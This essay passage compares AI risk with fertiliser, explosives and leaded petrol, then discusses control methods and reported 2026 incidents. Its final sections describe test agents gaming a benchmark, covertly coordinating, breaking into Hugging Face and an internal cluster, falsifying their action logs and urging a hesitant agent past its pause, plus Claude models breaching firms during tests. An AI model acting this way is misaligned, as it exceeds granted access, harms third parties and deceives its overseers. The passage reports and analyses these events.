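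The answer depends heavily on that 20%. If better seeds, irrigation and machinery could have raised productivity by 50% on their own, fertiliser's share falls to about a third by the same calculation. But other methods produce figures similar to the original answer. The geographer Vaclav Smil wrote in *Detonator of the population explosion* that almost two-fifths of the world's people would not be here without the process. Our World in Data's *How many people does synthetic fertilizer feed?* (2017) compares three widely cited estimates and finds that they mostly fall between 40% and 50%.

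Our World in Data's *World population fed by synthetic nitrogen fertilizers* (2026) runs to 2023, but its figures after 2008 add less than they seem to, because they hold the share of people fed by the fertiliser at 48% and multiply it by the growing population. It also cites a separate study by Rosa and Gabrielli, who estimated that the fertiliser fed about 3.8 billion people in 2019, roughly half the world's population.

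It doesn't follow that half of humanity owes its life to Haber, because someone else might well have found the same process a few years later, and rich countries use so much of their grain to feed animals that many people there could eat less meat and still have enough. But older sources of nitrogen would probably not have been enough. Our World in Data points out that peas and beans, which add nitrogen to the soil, yielded less than half as much as cereals in nineteenth-century Western Europe. Manure only returns nitrogen that is already on the farm, and much of today's manure comes from animals that eat fertilised crops.

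Even with generous allowances for all this, fertiliser's benefit is huge. No estimate of AI's benefits so far comes close to it, so anyone who supports the comparison has to argue from what AI might do later.

### Explosions in storage

Ammonium nitrate, a common nitrogen fertiliser, is stable in normal use but can explode if it burns in a confined space or if another explosion sets it off. Three of the worst accidents were:

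- **Oppau, September 1921.** A heap of about 4,500 tonnes of mixed fertiliser had set hard at BASF's own plant. Workers loosened it with small charges of dynamite, as they had done thousands of times before. This time part of the heap exploded and killed more than 500 people.
- **Texas City, April 1947.** A fire broke out on a ship with about 2,100 tonnes on board. The crew closed the hatches and let in steam to smother it, but ammonium nitrate supplies its own oxygen. The explosion and the fires that followed killed nearly 600 people.
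- **Beirut, August 2020.** About 2,750 tonnes had been sitting in a port warehouse for six years, despite repeated warnings from officials. The explosion killed more than 200 people and left about 300,000 homeless.

These harms were sudden, while fertiliser's other harms are mostly gradual. Experts understood the danger well by 1947 and very well by 2020, so the later accidents came more from poor handling than from gaps in scientific knowledge.

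Oppau is the most useful of the three for thinking about AI. The dynamite method had an excellent safety record, but the factory had recently changed how it made the fertiliser, and the new material was probably drier and less even. A company could make a similar mistake with an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own. For example, a bank's agent might handle customer records safely for a year. If the bank then installs a newer model, or lets the agent make payments as well, it may count the good year as evidence that the change is safe, when that year is rather weak evidence.

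The size of the accident would depend on what the agent can reach, much as the size of a fertiliser explosion depends on how many tonnes are in the heap. Limiting an agent's access is a fairly direct equivalent of limiting storage. But a heap at Oppau couldn't set off a heap in Texas, whereas thousands of companies may be running copies of the same AI model, with the same fault, when something triggers it.

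### Diversion to bombs

Diversion is the use of a product made for a peaceful purpose to do harm. The largest case by far was the German government's use of the Oppau plant in 1914. Small groups and individuals have also made bombs with fertiliser from ordinary suppliers. The Irish Republican Army's bomb in the City of London in 1993 killed one person and did hundreds of millions of pounds' worth of damage. Timothy McVeigh's bomb in Oklahoma City killed 168 people in 1995, and Anders Breivik's killed eight in Oslo in 2011.

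Governments responded by regulating fertiliser rather than banning it. The European Union, for example, bars shops from selling concentrated ammonium nitrate to the public and asks sellers to report suspicious purchases. Manufacturers can also blend ammonium nitrate with chalk, which makes it harder to detonate but still good for crops. These rules place little burden on farmers, because they buy by the tonne from dealers who usually know their farms.

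*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) lists chemicals that could go into weapons or explosives among the precedents for governing AI, and asks which norms from those fields would carry over. Some do, since an AI company can check who its customers are and train a model to refuse certain requests, which is a bit like adding chalk to fertiliser to make it harder to use in a bomb. But the size of a fertiliser order can expose a bomb-maker, while the amount someone uses a model reveals much less about them. Anyone who has the model's weights can also often remove the refusals more easily than a bomb-maker can remove the chalk.

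### Nitrogen in water and air

In 2005 the world's farms used about 100 million tonnes of nitrogen from the Haber-Bosch process, but people ate only 17 million tonnes in crops, dairy products and meat, according to a United Nations report cited by Erisman et al. Most of the difference escaped into the environment, though not all of it was wasted, since animals also provide hides, wool and transport.

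About 40% of the lost nitrogen turns back into harmless nitrogen gas. The rest moves through soil, water and air, and the same nitrogen can do several kinds of damage on the way. It may leave a field as ammonia and fall in rain on a heath, where a few vigorous grasses then crowd out other plants. It may then wash into a river and feed algae on the coast. When the algae die, the bacteria that decompose them use up the oxygen in the water, and fish suffocate or leave. In 2008, the marine scientists Robert Diaz and Rutger Rosenberg counted more than 400 of these "dead zones", with a total area of over 245,000 square kilometres, slightly larger than the United Kingdom.

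According to Erisman et al., the flow of nitrogen from land to coasts has doubled since pre-industrial times, and emissions of ammonia and nitric oxide into the air have grown about fivefold. The paper also reports that in large regions more than 10 kilograms of nitrogen fall on each hectare every year, compared with half a kilogram or less without human influence. Fields also release nitrous oxide, a powerful greenhouse gas, which is the main reason Sierra Club's *Lightning-on-Demand Could Create the Green Fertilizer We've Been Waiting For* attributes up to 3% of global emissions to the process.

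Most of the deaths come from air pollution, because ammonia helps to form fine particles that damage hearts and lungs. In 2015 the atmospheric chemist Jos Lelieveld and colleagues estimated that outdoor air pollution caused 3.3 million early deaths a year, about a fifth of them from farming, mainly through ammonia given off by fertiliser and manure. That would be around 660,000 deaths a year, while the three explosions killed fewer than 1,500 people in total. The estimate relies on models and assumes that all fine particles are about equally harmful, so it could be far off. But it would have to be several hundred times too high for the explosions to have killed more people than one year of farm pollution. This comparison is the best support the history gives for step 2 of the argument.

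Fertiliser's history also suggests how such harm grows. The share of applied nitrogen that ends up in the cereal harvest fell from about 80% in 1960 to about 30% in 2000. When a field is short of nitrogen, the crop takes up nearly all of the first fertiliser applied, but as farmers add more, each extra sack adds less food and more pollution. Something similar may happen with AI-made text. People will use it first where it helps most, perhaps to translate a doctor's instructions. Once it costs almost nothing, they will also use it to produce large numbers of near-identical articles about products such as mattresses, which help hardly anyone and make good articles harder to find.

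*The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI* gives a mathematical model of this process in which three failures reinforce one another. Producers of poor content don't bear the harm it does to everyone else. Platforms earn money from attention, so they promote whatever holds it. People check too few facts, because most of the benefit of checking goes to others. The paper recommends a tax on the pollution, standards for showing where content came from, and legal duties for platforms. A government can tax fertiliser by the sack, but to tax bad content it would need someone to decide what counts as bad, and that person would have a good deal of power over what people read.

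AI may also reduce this sort of pollution. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's model in *The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem* (2025) has AI process and pass on information more efficiently, but AI can also deprive news producers of income and make falsehoods cheaper to produce.

Another slow harm is loss of skill. You On AI Field Guide's *Cognitive Soil Depletion* compares a programmer who depends on AI to a field that is losing its topsoil. Fertiliser keeps the yield up, so the farmer doesn't notice the loss. Similarly, AI may keep a team's output up while its members understand less and less of what they produce. The analogy is untested, but researchers could test it fairly easily by taking the AI away for a day and seeing how well people do the work.

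### Leaded petrol, a slow harm that people foresaw

Nobody in 1909 predicted that fertiliser would cause dead zones. Leaded petrol is harder to excuse, because people already knew lead was poisonous and several experts predicted the harm. Miller uses leaded petrol as an analogy for an AI system that solves a narrow problem but causes a broader one.

Engines of the 1910s were prone to knocking, in which fuel ignites too early, wasting power and damaging the engine. In 1921 Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, found that a lead compound stopped the knocking. He had already shown that ethanol would work too, but General Motors couldn't patent ethanol, which comes from ordinary grain. Miller says that the company suppressed the safer solution because there was no money in it. Lead also had a practical advantage, since a few grams treated a gallon, whereas ethanol had to make up at least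 a tenth of the fuel. The company's president, Alfred Sloan, claimed that America couldn't spare the grain.

The first deaths came quickly, in October 1924, when five workers died of lead poisoning at a New Jersey refinery that made the additive. At a government conference the following May, Alice Hamilton, a specialist in industrial poisons at Harvard Medical School, argued that leaded petrol was a danger to the public as well as to workers. The Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that the poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before the public and the government noticed. A government committee then studied a few hundred drivers and garage workers for some months, found no good grounds for a ban, and recommended further research, which the government left largely to the industry.

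Henderson was right. The United States began to phase out leaded petrol only in the 1970s. Algeria was the last country to stop selling it for cars, in July 2021, 96 years after Hamilton's warning, and some small aircraft still use leaded fuel.

In 2022 Michael McFarland and colleagues calculated that more than 170 million Americans alive in 2015 had had harmful amounts of lead in their blood as young children, mostly from petrol, and that this exposure had cost the population about 824 million IQ points, or 2.6 per person. The United Nations Environment Programme says that the end of leaded petrol prevents over 1.2 million early deaths a year, but that figure is extrapolated from earlier national studies and is much less certain than McFarland's estimate.

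Some people also claim that lead caused a good part of the crime wave of the late twentieth century. Lead impairs children's self-control, and crime in the United States fell steeply in the 1990s, about twenty years after the country began removing lead from petrol. Miller says only that people have suggested this, which is sensible caution because many other things changed over the same years. Anthony Higney and colleagues pooled 24 studies in 2022 and found signs that researchers had published positive results more readily than negative ones. After correcting for this, they estimated that lead explained well under half of the fall in American homicides, and possibly very little of it.

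Miller's possible AI equivalents include a program that learns from racist data to charge some neighbourhoods more for insurance, and a companion chatbot that isolates lonely people further. The chatbot is quite similar to leaded petrol. It meets a real need, critics have already described the harm, and the company profits from the feature that causes it, because lonely users who talk for longer bring in more revenue. A committee that studied a few hundred users for some months would probably miss the harm too.

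He supports his advice to listen to the critics with a case in which the warning was right, but people also warned in the twentieth century about microwave ovens and power lines, and those fears mostly came to nothing. Hamilton and Henderson deserved particular attention because they knew how lead poisons people, and because workers at the refinery had already died. A warning about AI deserves more weight when it comes with similar evidence, such as a known mechanism and some early victims.

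Lead was much easier to give up than nitrogen. It was an additive, so refiners could take it out and still sell petrol, whereas nitrogen is the useful part of the fertiliser. When Sri Lanka abruptly banned imports of synthetic fertiliser in 2021, harvests fell sharply and the government reversed most of the ban within about seven months. Some harms from AI come from features that a company can remove, such as the tricks that keep a user talking to a chatbot, which would still work without them. Other harms come from the abilities that make AI useful. A company can't remove a model's ability to write convincing nonsense cheaply without also removing its ability to write convincingly and cheaply, so the best a government can hope for is the kind of careful use that it asks of farmers.

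### Counting the benefits and harms of AI

People could weigh fertiliser's benefits against its harms, at least roughly, because nitrogen atoms don't disappear. If farms take in 100 million tonnes of nitrogen and people eat 17 million, chemists can look for the other 83 million in rivers, soil and air. They can also measure lead in a drop of blood. We have no comparable way to track AI's effects. A misleading AI-written article may persuade a million readers or none, and an hour that AI saves a lawyer may go into better work, rest or unnecessary emails.

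The benefit of fertiliser was also easier to recognise than that of AI. Almost everybody agrees that food is good, and a harvest can be weighed. AI companies can count users and completed tasks, but those numbers show how much AI is used, not how much it helps, just as fertiliser sales don't show how much food was grown. The same result can also be a benefit to some people and a harm to others, as when a firm saves money by using fewer translators and those translators lose their living.

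Agricultural scientists have comparisons that AI researchers mostly lack. At Rothamsted in England, they have grown wheat since 1843 on neighbouring strips of one field, some with fertiliser and some without, so they can see what the fertiliser adds. Researchers can run short trials with AI by giving a tool to half of a company's staff, but finding a society without AI to compare with one that has it is much harder. The tools have reached most countries within a few years of each other, and people who never use them still read what others make with them.

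This doesn't make the slow harms of AI any smaller, but it means people will probably take even longer to agree about them than they did about nitrogen, which took a very long time. It also gives companies with a stake in the matter more room to say that nobody has proved anything, as the lead industry did for forty years.

The comparison with fertiliser fits today's AI products better than it fits superintelligence. People have plenty of time to notice a problem with fertiliser, and no amount of it can move by itself. Its history therefore can't show that AI's harms will all be slow.

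The fertiliser comparison gives a practical reason to start measuring early. In the 1960s the geochemist Clair Patterson wanted to know how much lead had been in the environment before industry, but so few uncontaminated samples were left that he had to dig into old snow in Greenland to get one. Researchers can still collect some evidence of how well students write without AI, or how much of the web people wrote themselves, but it gets harder every year.

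## The view that AI is a normal technology that spreads over decades

Half a century after the Oppau factory opened, only about an eighth of the world's people relied on synthetic fertiliser. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect AI to spread slowly too. They set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control, and that its large effects on the economy and society will take decades. They don't mean that it is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

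The argument that AI is a normal technology doesn't require AI to stop improving. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) warned that readers who came round to this view because OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them might have misunderstood it. Rapid gains on AI tests since then don't refute the argument, because it is mostly about what happens after a model gains an ability.

### Methods, applications and adoption

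Narayanan and Kapoor divide progress into stages that move at different speeds. The examples below are from Narayanan's slides for the World Bank.

| Stage | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Methods (new techniques and abilities) | Large language models | Computing costs, and researchers crowding around the same ideas |
| Applications (products that use the methods) | A code editor with AI | Unreliability, unwritten knowledge, and the need for real-world testing |
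| Adoption (people using the products and changing how they work) | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Habits, training, reorganisation and safety rules |

AlphaZero and driverless cars illustrate the difference between the first two stages. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human within hours by playing against itself. Driverless cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let them drive in harder conditions and collect better data, but this took more than twenty years. Unlike a bad move in a simulated chess game, a driving mistake can kill someone, so developers could only expand each round of testing a little. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Narayanan, Ajeya Cotra separates two delays: developers have to wait for the data, and people may not want to be test subjects while the system still has faults.

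Narayanan and Kapoor call the general problem a "capability-reliability gap". An AI agent that books the right flight 95 times out of 100 would be impressive in a demonstration, but it would leave a travel company that makes 10,000 bookings a day with 500 wrong tickets to sort out daily. In a February 2026 paper, they and Stephan Rabanser propose that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind (Berkman Klein Center, 2026).

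"AI as Normal Technology" also argues that benchmarks make AI products look closer to ready than they are. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, which mostly tests knowledge that a language model can retrieve. Preparing a legal filing takes judgement, and reasonable lawyers disagree about what a good one looks like. The tasks that would change the profession most are therefore the hardest to measure with a benchmark.

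Company demonstrations have similar problems. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. In the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues pointed out that the prompt was many thousands of lines long, and that Google had released neither the prompt nor the code. They still thought the experiment added to the evidence that agents can work for very long periods without getting stuck.

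### Electric motors in factories

The main historical evidence for slow adoption comes from the economist Paul David's 1990 study of how American factories adopted electric power. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, but by 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories, and they did not reach about half until around 1920. The large gains in productivity came in the 1920s.

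The layout of steam-powered factories was part of the reason, along with habit. One big engine turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and belts ran from the shaft to each machine. The machines that needed the most power had to stand closest to the engine, so they were often arranged over several floors. Many owners first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shaft and belts, which saved them very little.

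The gains came when engineers gave each machine its own small motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order the work was done, in light single-storey buildings. But this required a new factory, and it made little sense to demolish a sound old one. Workers also had more freedom in the new factories, so owners had to hire and train them differently.

If AI follows this pattern, a company that gives its staff a chatbot and changes nothing else is like a factory owner who put an electric motor on the old shaft. But the delay could be shorter for AI, because a company can change its software without waiting for a building to wear out.

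### Measuring the delay across many technologies

Electrification is a single case, and someone could have picked it because it was slow. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers fifteen technologies in 166 countries between 1820 and 2003. It measures how much each country used each technology, for example by the tonnage of its steamships or the number of its telephones.

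Records from the first years are often missing, so they inferred the starting date from how use grew later. In their model, use grows steeply soon after a technology arrives in a country and then flattens. Every country follows much the same curve, but some start later. If telephone use is still climbing steeply in one country and has flattened in another, the first country probably started later, even after allowing for differences in income.

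Comin and Hobijn found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, on average. The delay has shrunk from more than a century for steam and motor ships to less than twenty years for personal computers and mobile phones. It ends when a country starts using a technology, not when most people use it heavily. In later work with Martí Mestieri, Comin found that poor countries have been catching up with rich ones in how soon a technology arrives, while falling further behind in how much they use it. Technologies can therefore arrive sooner without people making full use of them sooner, so the shorter delay doesn't necessarily contradict Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubt that adoption is speeding up.

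The 45-year average includes many poor countries that adopted technologies long after the leaders, so it overstates the delay in a country like the United States. Treating it as a forecast for AI would be a mistake for that reason, and also because any date based on it depends on when we say AI was invented. The 45 years ended in the early 2000s if they began with the first neural networks of the late 1950s, but they end in 2062 if they began in 2017, when Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

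### Bhide's longer list

Amar Bhide reached a similar conclusion from a wider set of cases. In *The Boring Truth About AI*, a 2024 column for Project Syndicate, he compares AI with steam engines and vaccines. He supports the comparison with a book he wrote in 2008, in which he argues that such technologies come from a very long process with a great many participants, which nobody can direct from above.

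The view that AI is a normal technology describes the use of AI well, but the building of the most capable models less well. Millions of people are working out what to do with AI, while only a few companies build the most capable models, which takes enormous amounts of money and computing power. That makes building them look more like the wartime project to build an atomic bomb.

One of Bhide's own examples also shows how a slow process can speed up. Scientists worked on messenger RNA, the molecule in the best-known Covid-19 vaccines, for about thirty years before regulators approved the first such vaccine in December 2020. Manufacturers then delivered more than a billion doses within about a year, because governments had ordered them in advance and people badly wanted them. Someone who looked only at the first thirty years would have expected much slower progress. However, a hospital mainly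 needs a freezer and a nurse to use a vaccine, and whether AI could spread like this depends on how much organisations have to change first.

### Adoption in 2025 and 2026

AI chatbots gained users quickly. OpenAI reported 400 million weekly users of ChatGPT in February 2025 and 800 million that October. A survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite found that 40% of American adults had used generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, compared with 20% for personal computers after three years.

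Narayanan and Kapoor don't accept that these figures show fast adoption of AI. An IBM personal computer cost more than $1,500 in 1981, whereas anyone with a phone can try a chatbot for free. The figures also count a person who asks for one recipe a week the same as a programmer who uses AI all day. Measured in hours of use, they suggest, AI may have spread much more slowly than the personal computer did. This is a fair objection to the comparison, but a low price also makes a technology spread faster, so the price difference isn't a reason to ignore the growth.

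Firms have adopted AI more slowly. In the US Census Bureau's regular survey, the share that use it rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok discussed these figures in August 2026. Earlier Census figures were about half as high, but the question then covered only AI used in producing goods and services. If the share keeps rising by six points a year, half of American firms will use AI in about five years. That would be faster than the spread of electric motors, which took about twenty years to go from 5% to half of factory power. However, the survey counts a firm as a user even if it uses AI very little.

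AI has had little visible effect on the wider economy so far. Kapoor and Narayanan summarise the evidence in the journalist Derek Thompson's *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026): economic growth had been average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that seemed vulnerable to automation. National figures can hide losses in small occupations, though, and Narayanan and Kapoor had already noted substantial job losses among copywriters and translators.

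The number of users can grow much faster than the economic effects, partly because AI usually speeds up only part of a job. Suppose a legal case takes 40 hours, of which 10 go on drafting. If AI halves the drafting time, the firm saves 5 hours, or about 12% of the total. The client may not get a result any sooner, because the court date hasn't moved. To gain more, the firm has to change how it does the other 30 hours of work, and perhaps how it charges.

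Companies pay for software, training and checking straight away, and the benefits come later, if they come at all. Competition can also force companies to pass the benefits on to customers as lower prices, so AI can be useful without raising anyone's profits. Narayanan and Kapoor add that when a task becomes cheap to automate, its value usually falls, and people move to work that AI doesn't yet do.

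These figures fit the normal technology view so far, but they would look much the same now if a sharp rise were coming soon. American factories had gained little from electricity by 1900 and a great deal by 1929. Average economic growth is also what we would expect if AI weren't very useful. A better test will be whether companies that reorganise their work around AI begin to outperform those that don't.

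### Keeping AI under control

The essay bases its account of control on the difference between what an AI system can do and how much power it has. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, but they think people can still prevent a very capable system from getting enough power to cause a catastrophe. Those who worry about superintelligence mostly doubt this and want to make sure that such a system has good aims.

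"AI as Normal Technology" argues against relying on alignment alone or on a person approving every action. A person who has to approve thousands of actions soon stops reading them. Many other methods fall between these extremes. An auditor can test a system before release, a monitor can alert a person only when something unusual happens, and a circuit breaker can stop the system when it crosses a set limit. The paper also takes from computer security the principle of least privilege, which means giving a system only the access it needs for its task. For example, an agent that answers questions about deliveries could read addresses but not change them or issue refunds.

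They expect more and more human work to consist of this kind of supervision, much as factory workers went from doing manual tasks to running machines. They also expect people to stay in charge mainly because of market forces, since badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be worth buying. They give the example of driverless cars, where Waymo was cautious and now leads the industry, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its driverless unit.

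Their counterexample is social media, where it is very hard to show that a particular product harmed a particular person, so companies lose little by being careless. Leaded petrol had the same problem. Market forces therefore protect people best from harms that are quick and easy to trace, unlike those in the fertiliser comparison, which are slow and hard to trace.

"AI as Normal Technology" supports its whole account with a prediction that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. An AI that was better at such persuasion might talk its supervisors into giving it more power. The paper discounts experiments in which a chatbot persuaded people to give up a £20 bonus to charity, since people often donate willingly. Excluding such experiments makes the prediction about persuasion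 hard to test, because no ethics committee would allow one in which the participants stood to lose something important.

### Resilience instead of restriction

"AI as Normal Technology" gives governments nearly the opposite of Miller's advice on mustard gas. It rejects nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit who can get powerful AI, and prefers resilience, the ability to limit damage and recover from it. If criminals use AI to write fraudulent emails, it recommends that governments and companies improve email filters, browsers and staff training, because a model can't distinguish a fraudulent email from ordinary marketing. Against biological weapons, it favours screening orders for dangerous materials.

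Some policies, such as protecting whistleblowers and requiring companies to report accidents, help whether or not AI is a normal technology. Others help in one case and do harm in the other. Publishing a model's weights, for example, spreads power and helps defenders if AI is a normal technology, but makes a superintelligence harder to contain. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies of this second kind cautiously, and want governments to be ready to change course.

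Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject in May 2026 in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, which responds to Thompson. He had accepted their view of jobs, but thought AI's risks were abnormal enough for governments to stop companies from selling some products. They describe three features that make an intervention extraordinary: it acts on harm that hasn't happened yet, it restricts people who aren't responsible for the harm, and it bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these features a policy has, the better the reasons for it should be.

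By this standard, a licence to train large models would need a much better justification than a law making companies pay for damage. But waiting for harm before regulating works only if the first harm is limited. The Chemical Weapons Convention came after decades of gas attacks, and the world was able to learn from them because gas never came close to killing everyone.

The essay also explicitly excludes military AI, so its arguments don't apply to the most literal mustard gas comparison, in which an army deliberately builds a weapon and doesn't need customers or much proof of reliability.

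### Harm from systems that few people use

Slow adoption limits only the harms that depend on wide use. Fertiliser runoff became a problem only once millions of farmers used fertiliser, but a heap of fertiliser at Oppau exploded in 1921, when synthetic fertiliser was still a small industry. An AI system could similarly do great damage while very few people use it, or before its developer releases it.

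Kapoor and Narayanan agree that attackers, such as criminals, can cause harm without going through the slow process by which an organisation adopts a technology. In their May 2026 essay, their view of jobs depends on slow adoption, while their view of misuse depends on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. This is a reasonable reply, but it means that we can't use their argument about electric motors, even if it is correct, to judge the danger from criminals.

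A second possibility is that a company uses AI internally to improve AI. *Lab vs. Life*, a critique on the blog Second Thoughts, interprets the essay as claiming that each advance in AI must wait until people have widely used the previous one, and discusses reasons to doubt this. An AI system that becomes extremely good at programming might pick up general skills that let it improve in other areas without much real-world feedback.

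The essay contrasts AlphaZero with driverless cars. Progress is fast where a computer can check the result, as in much of programming and mathematics, and slow where someone has to test a drug on patients. Breaking into computers mostly belongs in the fast group, because a computer can check whether an attack worked. AI could therefore become dangerous in this area long before it changes hospitals or law firms. But Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI development already relies heavily on AI, and they expect its role to keep growing gradually, with no single moment when AI research takes off by itself.

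The third possibility is an accident during development or testing. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that risks arise mainly when people deploy AI, so the speed of laboratory progress doesn't matter directly. They also argued that a system that interpreted instructions dangerously literally would fail at minor tasks long before anyone gave it an important one. In July 2026 hundreds of agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Nobody had given those agents access to Hugging Face, so a process for deciding which systems should get more access couldn't have stopped them.

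Narayanan and Kapoor responded in September 2026 with *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. They conceded that they had paid too little attention to risks in development and evaluation, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They had also underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular areas, such as computer security, while staying weak in others.

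They kept the rest of their view. They say that known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, and that OpenAI didn't use them. They want companies to be legally liable for what their agents do, and they expect extra spending on control to help more than extra spending on alignment. They don't claim that control is solved, since more capable agents will need better methods.

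This position is more convincing than the original, but it weakens their case for relying on market forces. OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to avoid such an embarrassment, and the precautions already existed. If one of the best-funded companies in the industry didn't take them, we can't assume that others will.

They also think the incidents support their claim that AI's dangers grow gradually. The agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at covering their tracks. This is some evidence for gradual growth, but it comes from agents that people caught and can't show how a much more capable system would behave.

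Another critic, Brianna Rosen of Oxford University, told Cybernews that comparing AI with the Industrial Revolution gives people a false sense of security, because AI differs in speed and scale. Narayanan and Kapoor say they assume that AI will spread as earlier technologies did unless there is specific evidence that it won't. They also argue that nobody can put a useful probability on an AI catastrophe, because there is no set of similar past events to base it on. These positions can both be right, since many technologies have spread but no machine has taken control of its makers. If so, the history of electricity is good evidence about how soon AI will change the economy, but very little evidence about whether it could cause a catastrophe first.

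## The view that chemicals mislead because AI systems can act

A chemical can drift, burn or explode, but it does not plan, hide or respond to countermeasures, and an AI system might. This difference applies to mustard gas, dynamite and fertiliser alike, so anyone who takes it seriously has a reason to doubt every comparison between AI and chemistry.

An AI system can act in this sense without being conscious or having feelings. In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, Holden Karnofsky (2022) explains an AI's aims as the states of the world it calculates and plans to bring about, just as a chess program aims for checkmate.

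In the gas war, chlorine could not adapt to the gas mask. People had to find a way round the mask, and it took them about two years to arrive at mustard gas. A capable AI system may look for a way round a barrier itself, and it may need only hours.

### Testing something that may recognise a test

Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is mainly worried about testing. He wishes AI safety research were like car safety research, in which a company crashes some test cars, lets people drive the new model on quiet roads, and recalls it if a fault turns up later. The trials show fairly well what will happen in traffic, and the worst case is usually a few accidents. He groups chemistry with car safety because chemists can see how compounds interact in a controlled setting before anyone builds a large plant.

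This understates how hard it can be to foresee the harm a chemical will do. In 1930 Thomas Midgley, the chemist behind leaded petrol, breathed in a new refrigerant gas and blew out a candle with it to show that it was neither poisonous nor flammable. He was right, but the gas was a chlorofluorocarbon, and in 1974 chemists worked out that such gases could destroy the ozone layer.

Still, Midgley's gas would have destroyed ozone in a laboratory in 1930 if someone had thought to mix the two under strong ultraviolet light. When a chemical passes a test and does harm later, it is because the test left something out, not because the chemical concealed it, and a better test can include what was missed.

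A better test may not help if an AI system can tell that people are testing it. Suppose developers catch a model giving deceptive answers, change its training, and then catch it less often. Karnofsky says the model may have become more honest, better at deceiving them, or better at judging when they would catch it. All three would produce the same test results. He calls this the Lance Armstrong problem, after the cyclist who won the Tour de France seven times and seemed unusually clean until an investigation found he had been doping all along.

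Manufacturers can also design ordinary products to cheat on tests. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected an emissions test and reduced pollution until the test ended. Engineers had written that software, and investigators could find it. An AI model could learn to do something similar without anyone intending it, if its training rewards whatever looks good to the people or programs checking its work.

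Karnofsky also worries that a model which actually behaves well under supervision might stop doing so once it had enough power to escape correction. He compares this with King Lear, whose elder daughters flattered him until he had given them his kingdom. Soares makes the same point with his mock dictator.

Karnofsky also complains in his essay that the systems most worth studying don't exist yet, because current models are too weak to seriously deceive their supervisors. That was reasonable in 2022, but developers now have plenty of such deception to study.

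### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, with fewer safeguards than it applies to its public products. The test, ExploitGym, asks each AI agent to use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve hidden data. The designers had unintentionally made some of the tasks impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks.

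OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI testing organisation METR with Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to exchange messages and sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files within a week. On 11 July they broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, in an attack involving about 700 agents. By 19 July agents also had administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

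The agents were trying to get a passing score. METR found that within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task without solving it. But they had read a published description of the test and believed that an automated scorer would also check how they got the answer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how this scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

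Early accounts gave a different motive. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and OpenAI still describes looking up solutions as a main cause. METR based its account on the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked, in about 1,300 transcripts. Its account seems better supported, although METR had only six days on site and relied heavily on AI to read the material, using tools it calls often unreliable.

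Some of what the agents did has no counterpart in chemistry. They divided up the work, and one agent sent out roughly a tenth of all the assignments while it was active. Others volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own task but give the group useful information. The agents also looked for ways to falsify the record of their actions, and METR found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts. These were small, obvious trials, but METR could not rule out subtler ones.

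The agents also influenced one another. METR looked at 533 agents that had exchanged messages for some hours before the attack, and more than 90% of them joined in. OpenAI describes one agent that noted it should not harm real infrastructure and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and carried on.

It is harder to say whether the agents responded to countermeasures. Earlier that month OpenAI's engineers had rebuilt the shared service through which agents were communicating, which incidentally wiped the messages. By 8 July agents had found a new way to communicate. These agents came from a new set of runs and may have known nothing about the rebuild, even though their new method looks like a response to it. OpenAI thinks agents began communicating with each other in training, where it was teaching some models to work in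 teams.

### The companies that Anthropic's models breached

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet, and found three incidents in which a model had got into a real organisation's systems. The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model. The tests were supposed to run in isolated, fictional environments, but they were misconfigured.

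Anthropic says the models had been through their usual safety training but ran without the filters and monitoring it normally uses to prevent misuse. It stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it first found signs of a problem.

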